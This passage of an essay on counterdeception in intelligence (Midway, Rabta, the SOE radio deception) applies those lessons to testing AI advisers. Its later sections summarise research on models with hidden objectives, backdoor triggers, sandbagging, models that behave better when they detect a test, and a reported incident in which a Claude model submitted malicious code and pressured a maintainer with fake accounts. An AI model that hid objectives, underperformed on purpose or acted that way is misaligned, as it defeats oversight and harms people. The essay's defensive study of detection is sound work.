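In the spring of 1942 the Japanese navy planned to invade Midway, an American island base in the Pacific, and destroy the American fleet when it came to retake the island. American codebreakers had reconstructed about 90 per cent of the plan and used a false message about a water shortage on Midway to confirm the target. Radio operators made it seem that the fleet's aircraft carriers were still in the South Pacific while the carriers waited near Midway. On 4 June they ambushed the Japanese force and sank four of its carriers.

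Stech and Elsässer reconstructed what a Japanese analyst could have concluded beforehand. They used three hypotheses that the Japanese planners had considered, plus "other", and gave an ambush a prior probability of 9 per cent. They linked the hypotheses to the evidence in a Bayesian network, a computer model that applies Bayes' rule to many connected events.

| What the Americans would do | Prior | April | May | 3 June |
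|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be surprised, then come to retake Midway | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| Be surprised and stay away | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| Lie in wait near Midway | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |

Some of the evidence suggested that the Americans were hiding something. They had shot down every long-range reconnaissance aircraft that Japan sent to Midway and extended their own patrols from 500 to 700 miles. They had also occupied the reef where Japanese seaplanes were to refuel on their way to scout Pearl Harbor. When Stech and Elsässer entered only the indicators of denial and deception, the probability of an ambush rose from 9 to over 85 per cent. Entering all the evidence raised it to 98 per cent.

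In war games in early May, a Japanese officer raised the possibility that American carriers might ambush the Japanese force from the flank, but the umpire ruled out an effective response. On 2 June the naval staff estimated that the Americans had discovered the plan and might be sending carriers. The force at sea never received the warning, and the next day it estimated that no enemy carriers were nearby.

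Stech and Elsässer argue that the planners erred by considering the hypotheses one at a time instead of comparing all of them against all the evidence. ACH is meant to prevent this error, but it could not have fixed the failure to deliver the message of 2 June.

### Carriers heard but not seen

Japanese aircraft had seen two American carriers near the Solomon Islands in mid-May. After 17 May they saw none there, although the radio traffic from the area continued. The carriers also had no obvious purpose there. An analyst who recorded only the signals received would have missed the lack of sightings, which was evidence that the carriers had left.

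Failing to find the carriers in the south was evidence that they had left, but its strength depends on how well the Japanese were searching. Suppose their patrols had a 70 per cent chance of finding the carriers if they were still there. Finding nothing would then be 3.3 times as probable if the carriers had left as if they had stayed. If the patrols covered so little sea that they had only a 10 per cent chance, finding nothing would be just 1.1 times as probable, which is very weak evidence that the carriers had left.

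Heuer asks analysts to consider why expected evidence is missing. It may not exist, it may be impossible to observe, the enemy may be hiding it, or nobody may have looked. For example, before India's nuclear tests of 1998, American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer thinks analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see any indication if India was concealing its preparations.

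### Choosing the probabilities afterwards

Stech and Elsässer chose their probabilities 62 years after the battle, knowing who had won. To raise the probability of an ambush from 9 to 98 per cent, the evidence has to be about 500 times as probable if the Americans were waiting as it would be if they were not. If a Japanese analyst had judged it only ten times as probable, he would have put the chance of an ambush at about 50 per cent. The prior matters less here. With a prior of 1 per cent instead of 9, their weighting of the evidence would still give 83 per cent.

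Hindsight could easily have inflated that factor of 500. A garrison that feared an attack might extend its patrols and shoot down reconnaissance aircraft whether or not any carriers were near, but someone who knows about the ambush will tend to see those actions as part of it.

The researchers' simpler tables, which don't use probabilities, give a much weaker result. Their standard ACH table has 18 items of evidence. Six count against the Americans staying away, seven against an ambush, and nine against the response that Japan expected. By Heuer's rule, the Americans would probably have stayed away. The corrected table favors an ambush, with seven items against it, eight against staying away, and nine against the expected response. But one of the 18 items is the sighting of American carriers on the morning of the battle, which came too late for any planner to use. Without it, an ambush and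 staying away are tied.

The tables would still have been useful to the Japanese, because both show the most evidence against the assumption behind the whole operation. That might have persuaded the planners to search harder for the carriers. A fair test of the probability method would use analysts who did not know the outcome, and would mix this evidence with cases that involved no deception.

### The fire at Rabta

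On 14 March 1990 a fire broke out at a factory in Rabta, Libya. The United States and West Germany believed the factory made poison gas, while Libya said it made medicines. Two days later, the Roanoke Times ran a Washington Post report, *Libyan Plant Disabled* (1990), in which American and Libyan officials described the plant as badly damaged and unable to function. Libya's ambassador to Italy promised to execute the culprit on the spot.

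According to Bruce, an analyst who had just taken the CIA's course on deception used ACH to discover that the Libyans had staged the fire. They had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke and sent ambulances to suggest casualties. The plant was intact and still producing chemical weapons. Publishing the discovery was controversial because it exposed the mistake in earlier intelligence reports.

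The case shows why it helps to ask how likely the evidence would be if a hypothesis were false. Smoke and ambulances would be almost as likely at a staged fire as at a real one, so they could not settle whether the fire was real. Serious damage to the main buildings would be hard to fake without wrecking the plant that Libya wanted to protect.

ACH may not deserve all the credit, however. *Libyans Detain Chemical Plant Fire Suspects* (Roanoke Times, 1990) reported that five days after the fire, a French company disclosed that satellite photographs showed the main buildings apparently untouched, with black marks only on small buildings about 800 yards away. NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*, a history of the Libyan programme, also mentions reports that convoys of trucks had left the plant just before the fire and that the workers had been given an unexpected holiday. Anyone with this information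 had good reason to suspect a hoax.

Bruce does not say whether the analyst reached his conclusion before the French photographs appeared. He also helped build the CIA's work on deception and wrote without access to classified records. Even if his account is entirely right, one success is not enough to estimate how often analysts using ACH have missed a deception or suspected one that was not there.

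### Tests with working analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, report a controlled test with 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half of them to a half-day of training in ACH. All 50 then tried to work out which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to.

The analysts knew what share of the population each tribe made up, from 5 to 45 per cent. They also had 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each was in every tribe. By Bayes' rule, the right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent.

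| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Considered how well the evidence discriminated | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 (60%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 (64%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |

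Training changed how the analysts worked but did not make them noticeably more accurate, and neither group did much better than the 25 per cent they would have got by guessing. Because there were so few analysts, the true effect of training on accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better. Few of the trained analysts followed the whole method. Only five based their judgement solely on the evidence against each tribe, as ACH requires. Most weighed the evidence for and against, as the untrained analysts did.

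The test has a more basic limitation for detecting deception. The analysts were given the names of all four tribes and told that the man had taken a truth serum, so they had no neglected explanation to think of and no planted evidence to find. ACH might help most with those two tasks. In response to the general complaint that their task was too tidy, Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that does not help with clear information is unlikely to help with murky information. Their argument seems right for weighing evidence but is less convincing for thinking of new explanations, though the experiment gives no reason to believe that ACH helps with that either.

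Heuer claims that ACH guarantees a sound process, improves the odds of a right answer and leaves a record that colleagues can check, though he does not promise that the answer will be right. The record is less useful if analysts reach conclusions that do not match their own tables, as nine of 25 did in the British test.

Other evidence is mixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) cites a 2000 study by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, which found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal methods. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment with 24 people in which ACH reduced bias only among those with no experience of analysis. *Integrated Cognitive-neuroscience Architectures for Understanding Sensemaking (ICArUS)* (Burns, 2014) reports that significant biases remained in experiments whose design effectively forced everyone to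 use ACH. Burns suggests that experienced analysts may already do much of what the technique asks. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) still describes the empirical support as limited.

A staff could reasonably use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to widen its list of explanations and find the evidence that separates them. The staff has less reason to trust a count of the evidence for and against each explanation, particularly when one explanation is much rarer than the others.

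### The deception checklist

ACH requires analysts to consider deception but gives them little help in judging it. Many use a checklist by Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst, which The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* summarises. The checklist covers the adversary's motive, opportunity, means and past practice, his ability to manipulate the source, and the quality of the evidence.

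A Japanese officer who applied the checklist in late May 1942 would have learned little from its opening questions. The Americans obviously had a motive to hide their carriers, and they had radios they could use to do it. Past practice might have helped more, but an enemy can try something new, and a service that has missed earlier deceptions will have a misleading record of them.

The question about sources would have been far more useful. The belief that the carriers were still in the south depended heavily on radio signals, which the Americans could send from anywhere. Sightings by Japanese pilots would have been harder to fake. Heuer suggests adding a scale to the ACH table for how easily someone could fake each item. An officer who did this would have given the signals little weight, and might then have noticed how little other recent evidence he had.

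The same question works well for an AI adviser's recommendation, which may depend on a web page anyone can edit or on a count a battery's own soldiers made that morning.

### One faulty source or a coordinated pattern

Stech and Elsässer's distinction between local faults and global deception can matter greatly when several sources err together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that an aerial photograph, an agent and a radio intercept all wrongly indicate an attack in the south. Assume that each would be wrong in this way in 5 per cent of weeks through some fault of its own, and that a coordinated deception would produce all three errors half the time. Three independent faults would coincide in only one week in 8,000, so the pattern is 4,000 times as probable under deception. Even if such a deception occurs in only one week in 1,000, the chance that this is one of those weeks is about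 80 per cent. If deception would also produce a particular single error half the time, that error alone would raise the chance only to about 1 per cent.

This reasoning does not extend to the twelve headquarters that share the logistics tool, because one outdated table could mislead them all. Investigators should look instead for separate faults that benefit the same enemy. If someone has edited a maintenance bulletin to understate the need for spare parts, and a supplier's document contains a hidden instruction to delay the same parts, coincidence is a poor explanation. It would also suggest deception if the tool delayed missiles mainly in the sector where enemy aircraft were gathering, because an outdated table would usually affect every sector alike.

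### Four explanations for slanted advice

The staff could set out four hypotheses about the logistics tool in a table. The first is honest error, in which the tool works as intended but has made a run of poor judgements. The second is bad data, in which the tool is using wrong figures that nobody planted. The third is a training flaw, in which the tool has learned something its developers did not intend, perhaps because its examples came from peacetime, when missiles were less urgent. The fourth is manipulation, in which an adversary has caused the slant by any route, including planted figures.

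The numbers below are illustrative. Each is the percentage chance of making the observation if the hypothesis is true.

| Observation | Honest error | Bad data | Training flaw | Manipulation | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every delay has a true reason, such as a damaged bridge | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | No |
| About ten missile and parts delays a week for eight weeks | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Yes, against honest error |
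| Delays continue after the staff correct the figures | 5 | 5 | 95 | 70 | Yes, against honest error and bad data |
| An earlier copy of the model, given the same inputs, shows no slant | 20 | 5 | 40 | 60 | Yes, mainly against bad data |
| The slant is worst where enemy aircraft are gathering | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | Yes, in favour of manipulation |
| The log of software changes has no unexplained entries | 95 | 95 | 95 | 70 | Slightly, against manipulation |

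If an officer treated anything at or below 10 per cent as inconsistent, two observations would count against honest error, two against bad data, and none against a training flaw or manipulation. Those last two hypotheses would be tied under Heuer's rule.

Bayes' rule separates them. Suppose that before these observations the staff put honest error at 60 per cent, bad data at 25, a training flaw at 14 and manipulation at 1. If we multiply each figure by the chances in its column, treating the observations as independent, the probability of a training flaw is 84 per cent and that of manipulation is 15 per cent. The evidence is about 2.4 times as probable under manipulation as under a training flaw, but the flaw was 14 times as likely beforehand. Analysts who ignored base rates, as most of those trained in ACH did in the British test, would wrongly judge manipulation the most likely explanation.

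The staff should stop relying on the tool's advice about missiles under either explanation, so it can do this before the cause is known. To find out whether an enemy is responsible, investigators need evidence that would be common under manipulation and rare under an innocent flaw. They could search the contractor's fine-tuning examples for any that favour delaying missiles and whose stated origin is false. If the chance of finding such examples were 40 per cent under manipulation and 1 per cent otherwise, finding them would raise the probability of manipulation from 15 to about 88 per cent. Finding none would lower it only to about 10 per cent, because the enemy could have manipulated the tool in another way.

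## Testing a suspect source

Analysts who only wait for evidence may never get any that distinguishes manipulation from an innocent flaw. According to Stech and Elsässer, R. V. Jones advised targets of deception to provoke such evidence by staging an event, or exploiting one that was going to happen anyway, so that the enemy has to reveal more. An honest source and a controlled one would need to react differently to the event.

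The Japanese navy missed such an opportunity in late May 1942, when radio signals suggested that American aircraft carriers were still in the South Pacific. The signals came from a seaplane tender and a heavy cruiser, which steamed around the Coral Sea exchanging the kind of messages that carriers send, a trick General Douglas MacArthur had proposed on 24 May. Stech and Elsässer suggest that a realistic Japanese feint towards New Guinea or Australia might have exposed the deception. Real carriers would probably have moved to meet the feint or launched aircraft, while the two ships could do little but keep transmitting. But the feint would have used ships and fuel, and American codebreakers might have read the orders for it.

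### The water shortage on Midway

The Americans ran an experiment the same month that took fewer resources. They had read enough Japanese signals to know that a large force would attack a place the Japanese called "AF". Codebreakers in Hawaii and Melbourne were sure this was Midway, but for several days in mid-May some analysts in Washington thought it might be Samoa, the American west coast or Hawaii.

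Joseph Rochefort, who ran the codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor, asked his colleague Jasper Holmes how they could confirm that AF was Midway. Holmes, who knew about Midway's water supply, proposed ordering the island's commander to report by radio, in plain English, that the equipment for making fresh water had broken down. The order would go by undersea cable from Oahu, so the Japanese could not overhear it. Another codebreaker, Joseph Finnegan, expected the Japanese on Wake Island to overhear the radio report and pass it to Tokyo.

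On 22 May the codebreakers in Melbourne published a translation of a Japanese intelligence report, which said that the air unit at AF had told Pearl Harbor it had only enough water for two weeks. The analysts added that they had asked Hawaii to check the message, because if it was authentic, AF must be Midway. Their translation is better evidence because they apparently did not know about the ruse and so had no reason to look for the answer Rochefort wanted.

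A report of a water shortage at AF was strong evidence that AF was Midway, because the Japanese would hardly have sent one if AF were anywhere else. The absence of a report would have been much weaker evidence against Midway. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, estimated that his listeners picked up 60 per cent of Japanese messages and could read 40 per cent of those, or 24 per cent altogether. Suppose that the Japanese were certain to send one report if AF was Midway, and that there was a one in 1,000 chance of a similar report otherwise. Someone who had put the chance of Midway at 50 per cent should have raised it to 99.9 per cent after reading the report. If no report had appeared, he should have lowered it only to 43 per cent.

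Historians have disagreed about how this happened. Frederick Parker's *A Priceless Advantage*, the official United States Cryptologic History account, states that "no direct evidence exists" for the episode, because Parker had searched Nimitz's message files and war diary and found no order to Midway. Donald Showers, a retired admiral, then wrote to say that he had been sitting at the next desk. Parker published Showers's account in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, and it is the main source for Holmes's part in the story above. Holmes's own memoir puts the conversation at Rochefort's desk and gives Finnegan a larger part.

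A more important disagreement is about what the test changed. NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021) says Nimitz could not commit his limited forces on a hunch, which suggests he was waiting for the result. But according to the official account, he told Washington on 16 May that he expected the main Japanese force to attack Midway. Two days later he hurried his carriers back to Pearl Harbor and moved his submarines north-west of Midway. The test seems to have settled the argument in Washington more than it changed Nimitz's mind.

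The water message showed only that AF meant Midway. The Japanese would have used AF the same way in false plans, so the message could not show that the plans were real. Nimitz had acknowledged this risk when he wrote that he knew the enemy's intentions "unless the enemy is using radio deception on a grand scale". Rear Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded in Alaska, thought the Japanese were doing that. He refused to rely on accurate reports of an attack on the western Aleutians and stationed his main force 400 miles south of Kodiak.

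### The captured radios in the Netherlands

The British had better opportunities to test their agents in the occupied Netherlands but used those opportunities less well. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), Britain's sabotage organisation, parachuted Huub Lauwers into the country as a radio operator in November 1941. The Abwehr, German military intelligence, caught him in March 1942 and made him transmit to London.

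SOE had prepared for this by giving each operator a security check, a deliberate mistake to include in every genuine message. According to Time's *Operation North Pole*, a 1953 review of a book by the Abwehr officer Hermann Giskes, Lauwers was supposed to garble every 16th letter. He left out the errors to warn London that he was a prisoner, but London answered as usual. Three days later it told him to prepare for an important drop, and on 28 March an agent and four containers of supplies came down to a German reception party.

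Giskes kept up the deception, which the Germans called Englandspiel ("England game"), for about 20 months. The British made almost 200 drops of people and supplies. The Germans captured 54 agents. They executed 47 of them by Time's count, though later accounts put the number who died at about 50. Other captured operators also left out their checks, and Lauwers even worked the letters of "caught" into his messages.

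An omitted check can be innocent, because a frightened operator may forget it. But a forgetful operator should have included it in some messages and left it out of others. A badly trained operator might omit it every time, but that would explain the omission on one radio, not on several. SOE could have compared these explanations using the evidence it already had.

Leo Marks, who ran SOE's codes, found another sign. Agents based their codes on words from a memorised poem, and the slightest slip could make a message unreadable (*Writing Codes, Movies and Now a Book*). *The lighter side of sabotage* (Rouse, 1998), a review of Marks's memoir *Between Silk and Cyanide*, reports that about 20 per cent of agents' messages were unreadable when they reached London in early 1943, but none of those from the Netherlands were. If one message in five was normally unreadable, the chance of receiving 20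 readable messages in a row would be about 1 per cent, and the chance of receiving 50 would be one in 70,000. Marks concluded that German experts were encoding the Dutch messages at leisure.

His superiors were not persuaded, so he devised a test. He sent a message to the Netherlands so muddled that only an expert cryptographer could decipher it. A genuine agent would ask London to repeat it, while a German cryptographer might work it out. Nobody asked for a repeat, but his superiors still did not accept that the Germans controlled the radios.

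Their doubts had some basis, since an honest agent might have missed the transmission or thought it too dangerous to reply. Marks could have measured how often this happened by sending equally muddled messages to agents in Norway or France whom SOE had good reason to trust. If nine in ten of those agents had asked for a repeat, missed transmissions and caution would have been unlikely to explain the silence of several Dutch operators.

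Marks later described a simpler test, in which a British signaller ended an exchange with "HH", for *Heil Hitler*, as German operators did. The operator at the other end sent "HH" straight back. A Dutch agent would have been puzzled, but a German would answer from habit.

SOE also made demands that Giskes could not meet. *Blunders behind enemy lines* (Watt, 1998) reports that whenever London pressed for a particular agent to come home, that agent supposedly had an accident. The work was dangerous, so one accident would have proved little. A run of accidents affecting only agents whom London had recalled was much stronger evidence that the network was compromised, because a genuine network could have sent at least some of them home.

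Giskes prepared for the checks he could foresee. He planted newspaper stories about sabotage that had never happened, blew up a barge full of junk in Rotterdam, and had German agents secretly escort a few shot-down British airmen to Spain. The British could then confirm from other sources that their network was active. When two captured agents escaped and told the truth, he sent word that they were working for Germany, and the British locked them up.

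Accounts differ on why London was so slow. According to The Spectator (1953), a Dutch inquiry after the war left a suspicion of treachery at SOE headquarters. M. R. D. Foot, whose official history drew on all the surviving papers (Judd, 2002, *Mission not accomplished*), blamed good German police work and incompetence in London. Rouse thinks SOE was afraid to admit the disaster while rivals wanted to take over the organisation. Incompetence seems more likely, because Foot found that other sections also ignored signs that the Germans had captured their radios (cited in van der Mandele).

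Marks's part is harder to check. His first report on the Dutch messages is missing from the archives, and he published his memoir 55 years after the events. Watt writes that he struggled for two years to convince his superiors, but if he first became suspicious in early 1943, he had little more than a year before Giskes ended the deception in April 1944.

### What a test gives away

The eighth maxim in the CIA's *Deception Maxims* is that a deception is more likely to succeed when the deceiver gets accurate feedback from the target, because he can drop the stories that fail and repeat those that work. Giskes could tell from each parachute drop that the British still believed him. But a deception can succeed without feedback, and Nimitz probably never learned that the Japanese had believed the false signals from the Coral Sea.

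A careless test can also give the deceiver feedback. The CIA's *Review SOE in France* describes another captured operator who left out his security check to warn London. Headquarters replied, "Why have you forgotten security check? Hereafter please include." The Germans learned from this reply that a check existed, that their prisoner had withheld it, and that London still trusted him.

Withholding information from a suspect source can itself reveal the suspicion. After the two escaped agents had told their story, London's messages to all ten captured radios became uniformly dull, and Giskes could see that something had changed. On 1 April 1944 he sent SOE a mocking farewell. Watt takes this as a response to being found out, though Rouse says nobody seems to know why he stopped. To leave Giskes unsure, London would have had to keep sending plausible orders, and perhaps supplies, to people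 it knew were Germans.

A test therefore works best if the source cannot tell it from ordinary business, either when it arrives or from what the tester does afterwards. The water message met both conditions. The security check could have met them too, and it did later, when SOE restarted its work in the Netherlands. The Germans caught two of the new agents, but this time London understood the agents' deliberate mistakes.

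### Questions with known answers

Anyone testing an AI adviser has advantages that Marks lacked. Engineers can restart a model from the same state before each test, so earlier tests cannot affect its later answers. Many models vary their answers at random, but testers can repeat a question a hundred times to see how often each answer appears.

The simplest test is to ask questions whose answers the staff already knows, as case officers do with their agents. NewsGuard tested chatbots this way, using claims it had already established were false. A staff with a logistics tool could collect 200 old supply requests on which experienced officers agree and check whether the tool's answers match theirs.

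A good result shows that the tool is competent, but is weaker evidence that nobody has altered it. An adversary gains most by misleading staff about matters they cannot yet check, such as where the next attack will fall, and has good reason to leave the tool's answers on settled matters alone. A controlled agent likewise tells the truth when he knows his employers can check his answers. The test is more useful for finding planted documents or poisoned public text, whose effects are usually less selective.

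### Paired questions

Paired questions can reveal a slant even when nobody knows the right answer. The staff writes two versions of a question that are identical except for whose interest is at stake, then compares the answers. For example, an analyst could describe a border incident between two countries, ask which side was probably at fault, then ask again with the names swapped. The question has to contain all the relevant facts, because otherwise a sound adviser may reasonably treat the two countries differently based on their histories.

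Suppose the staff writes 200 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair have the same weight, destination, urgency and remaining stock, but one is for air-defence parts and the other is for truck parts. An unaltered tool would delay about 20 of each kind. The altered tool in the earlier example would delay about 50 for air-defence parts and 19 for truck parts. If the pairs are varied enough to count as separate trials, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests.

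The gap would show that the tool has a slant, but not who caused it. To help separate manipulation from a training flaw, the staff could then write new pairs in which every request is for missiles but only one of the two batteries is in the sector where enemy aircraft are gathering. If the slant were much worse in that sector, that would suggest manipulation.

The same method can show whether an adviser just repeats what its user believes. An officer can present the same evidence twice, saying first that he expects an attack in the north and then that he expects one in the south. If the recommendation changes to match his stated opinion, he should not count the adviser's agreement as confirmation.

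### Replaying past decisions

A staff that has kept everything the tool received, including the documents it looked up, can rerun past decisions. If the tool misbehaves only when a hidden trigger is present, this is a better test than inventing questions, because the original inputs will contain the trigger and the invented questions probably will not.

Investigators can also rerun a request with one document removed at a time. If the request came with ten documents, they could run it 20 times with all ten and 20 times without each one, for a total of 220 runs, which might take a computer about an hour. If the tool usually recommends a delay until they remove a certain maintenance bulletin, they can start with that bulletin's edit history. The method can fail if two planted documents each have the same effect, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

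Replaying past decisions works less well as a test of a model's judgement when its training data included the outcomes. A model trained on accounts of a battle, for example, may seem to predict the result brilliantly. Investigators can avoid this by testing the version that was in service at the time, or by replaying decisions that never became public.

### Searching for triggers

No staff can try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 billion billion five-word sequences, and a computer that tried a million of them each second would need about three million years. Triggers can also be longer, or consist of a topic or a date. The scanners described earlier avoid most of this work by looking for traces of the trigger in the model, but they sometimes find none.

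Defenders can instead concentrate on the inputs most likely to trigger a backdoor. A backdoor in a military AI adviser is useful to an enemy only if something triggers it when the enemy needs it, probably in a crisis, so the staff can simulate one. They can give a copy of the tool a week of invented wartime requests, with realistic dates, place names, unit names and enemy movements, and compare its advice with what it gives in a quiet week. This is Jones's planned experiment, and it costs far less than sending a fleet towards New Guinea. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls only a little, because the staff may have left out the detail that triggers it.

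### Blind audits

Researchers can measure how well such methods work by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. They gave it invented documents describing 52 quirks of these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited quirks described only in the documents.

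Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. The three that could examine the weights and training data found it by combining data searches, probing questions and tools that interpret a model's internal activity. The fourth team could only question the model, and did not find the objective.

The result is encouraging for developers but less so for a headquarters that rents its AI adviser, because the headquarters has the same access as the team that failed. Only one team had that level of access, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The teams also examined only one model, which did have a hidden problem, so the exercise could not show how often they would have reported a problem in a model without one.

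Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* tested AI agents on the same game. The agents could question the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. They found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of single investigations, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42 per cent. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance, would succeed at least once about 75 per cent of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

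In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Training the underperforming models on a single correct demonstration restored their full performance, which would be very useful to someone who only wanted honest work from them. But the same training also improved some of the models that had not been underperforming deliberately, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

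*AuditBench* (2026) provides a broader test, using 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, opposing AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and the models do not disclose them when asked directly. An AI investigator did best with tools that used other models to generate many varied questions. Some tools that worked well on their own gave it little help, apparently because it could not make good use of their results. Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from written documents were considerably easier to catch than those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour itself.

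This last finding limits what a ministry can learn from any success rate. The researchers chose how to hide each behaviour, and an enemy might choose a method that is harder to detect. But asking varied questions worked well, so a customer without access to the weights may be able to do more than the failure of Anthropic's fourth team suggested.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests are also less reliable if a model can detect that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed several models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a group of people. Those models are now well over a year old.

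Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, Schoen and colleagues found that it can. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

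The UK AI Security Institute ran into the same difficulty after a test in July 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario and reported the results that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. But when the investigators asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

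Staff who relied on asking this model about its conduct would have been reassured. The replay was more informative because it recorded what the model did. It could not fully show why the model acted as it did, since a model that treats a scenario as a test may continue to do so after being told that the target is real. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and that their output more often mentioned being tested. The attack rate alone does not show whether these models behave better or are better at recognising tests.

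Rerunning a test does not solve this problem. Suppose a model gives slanted advice on a quarter of the questions it takes to be real and on none that it takes to be tests, and that it recognises four in five test questions. It will then give slanted advice on 5 per cent of test questions, so a staff that asks 100 different ones will almost certainly see some. But if the staff asks the same question 100 times and the model recognises it as a test each time, none of the answers will be slanted.

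Real inputs are the hardest to recognise as a test, which is another reason to replay past decisions. The staff can also mix invented requests with the week's genuine ones. If the developer is under suspicion, the staff has to hide the tests from the developer too. A fresh copy of the model has no memory of earlier tests, but the company that runs it may record every question, and an insider there could read the tests as easily as Giskes read London's messages.

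## Organising for detection and acting on it

Somebody has to run these tests, and keep running them even in years when they find nothing. American intelligence agencies have twice built up a group of specialists in foreign deception and then let it disperse. Bruce, who recounts this history, joined the first CIA unit in 1984, helped restart the work in the 1990s, and now argues for rebuilding it.

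### Two attempts at a specialist unit

Before the 1980s the agencies studied deception only occasionally. Harris (1973), in *On Countering Strategic Deception*, found nothing in the public record to confirm that the United States had a counterdeception capability, though he called that record "notoriously murky".

Much of the pressure for one came from the Reagan White House. Its staff noticed that secret reports from human sources described a fairly benign Soviet Union, in much the same terms as the propaganda the KGB aimed at Western academics and journalists. The sources might have believed what they said, or read the same newspapers. But if the KGB had shaped the secret reports too, they were not an independent channel.

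The CIA set up its first counterdeception group in 1982 under William Casey, a wartime intelligence officer who collected books on deception. It had fewer than ten analysts, who began by working out what Soviet spies had revealed about American satellites and how Moscow might use that knowledge to mislead them. In 1984 the group brought together about 75 senior officials and experts to debate whether the Soviets had ever practised strategic deception against the United States, or could. Bruce wrote the report on the meeting and sorted the participants into believers, non-believers and agnostics, few if any of whom changed their minds.

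A seven-day course on deception followed in 1985, and one of its graduates later exposed the staged fire at Rabta. Many of the CIA's operations officers disliked the effort because they remembered the Nosenko affair and how the hunt for a Soviet master plot had harmed their work. Soon after Casey left in January 1987, the agency reassigned the group's analysts and gave their posts to other subjects. A few years later it dropped the course, citing a lack of interest.

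James Woolsey, who took over the CIA in 1993, asked what deception training analysts received and learned that there was none. He compared this to a navy that did not teach its sailors to swim. With support from Congress, the agencies formed a new joint committee, with Bruce as its executive secretary. They completed a study of deception by ten foreign states in 1998 and a plan to counter it in 2000. Between 2002 and 2015, more than 750 people graduated from a certificate programme in the subject. Bruce thinks that, apart from this teaching, the work was in decline soon after the attacks of September 2001 and had nearly stopped within a year or two of the 2002 misjudgement of Iraq's weapons.

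Most of the achievements he lists are courses, committees, studies and awards. He describes only two deceptions that American analysts uncovered, Rabta and the disguised Soviet command posts, and it was the Air Force that found the command posts. Classified records may contain others. His account is better evidence that agencies can build such a capability than of how much deception it caught.

### Why the work faded

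Bruce blames poor organisational fit, overconfidence, and competition from more urgent threats. Detecting deception involves collection, analysis and counterintelligence, so no department saw it as its own. The CIA put its first group in an office for global issues, apparently because the office that studied the Soviet Union did not want it.

The overconfidence came from success. By the early 2000s, many analysts accepted watching for deception as a normal part of their job. Managers could then argue that every analyst should be a deception analyst, which made specialists look unnecessary.

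Money went to urgent threats rather than counterdeception because analysts seldom discover a major deception. If a good unit has a one in ten chance of finding one in any year, it has a 59 per cent chance of finding none in five years. In that case, officials reviewing its budget would see the same empty record as they would for a useless unit. Planting test cases would give officials another way to judge the unit.

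A unit that finds a deception also exposes an earlier mistake, as happened with Rabta, and Bruce says that such work wins few allies. An officer who proved that an enemy had altered the logistics tool would also prove that twelve headquarters had followed bad advice for eight weeks, that a purchasing office had approved the tool, and that its developer had missed the tampering. All of them would rather blame an outdated table of missile consumption. The investigator should therefore report to somebody who neither chose the tool nor used it.

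Bruce supports rebuilding by citing his own study of eight major intelligence failures. Denial contributed to all eight and deception to six. But he chose only failures, and adversaries presumably hide things when intelligence succeeds too, so the figures cannot show how much difference a specialist unit would make. He accepts that it is reasonable to argue against rebuilding on the grounds that budgets are tight, other threats are more pressing, and major deceptions are rare.

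### A specialist staff or every analyst

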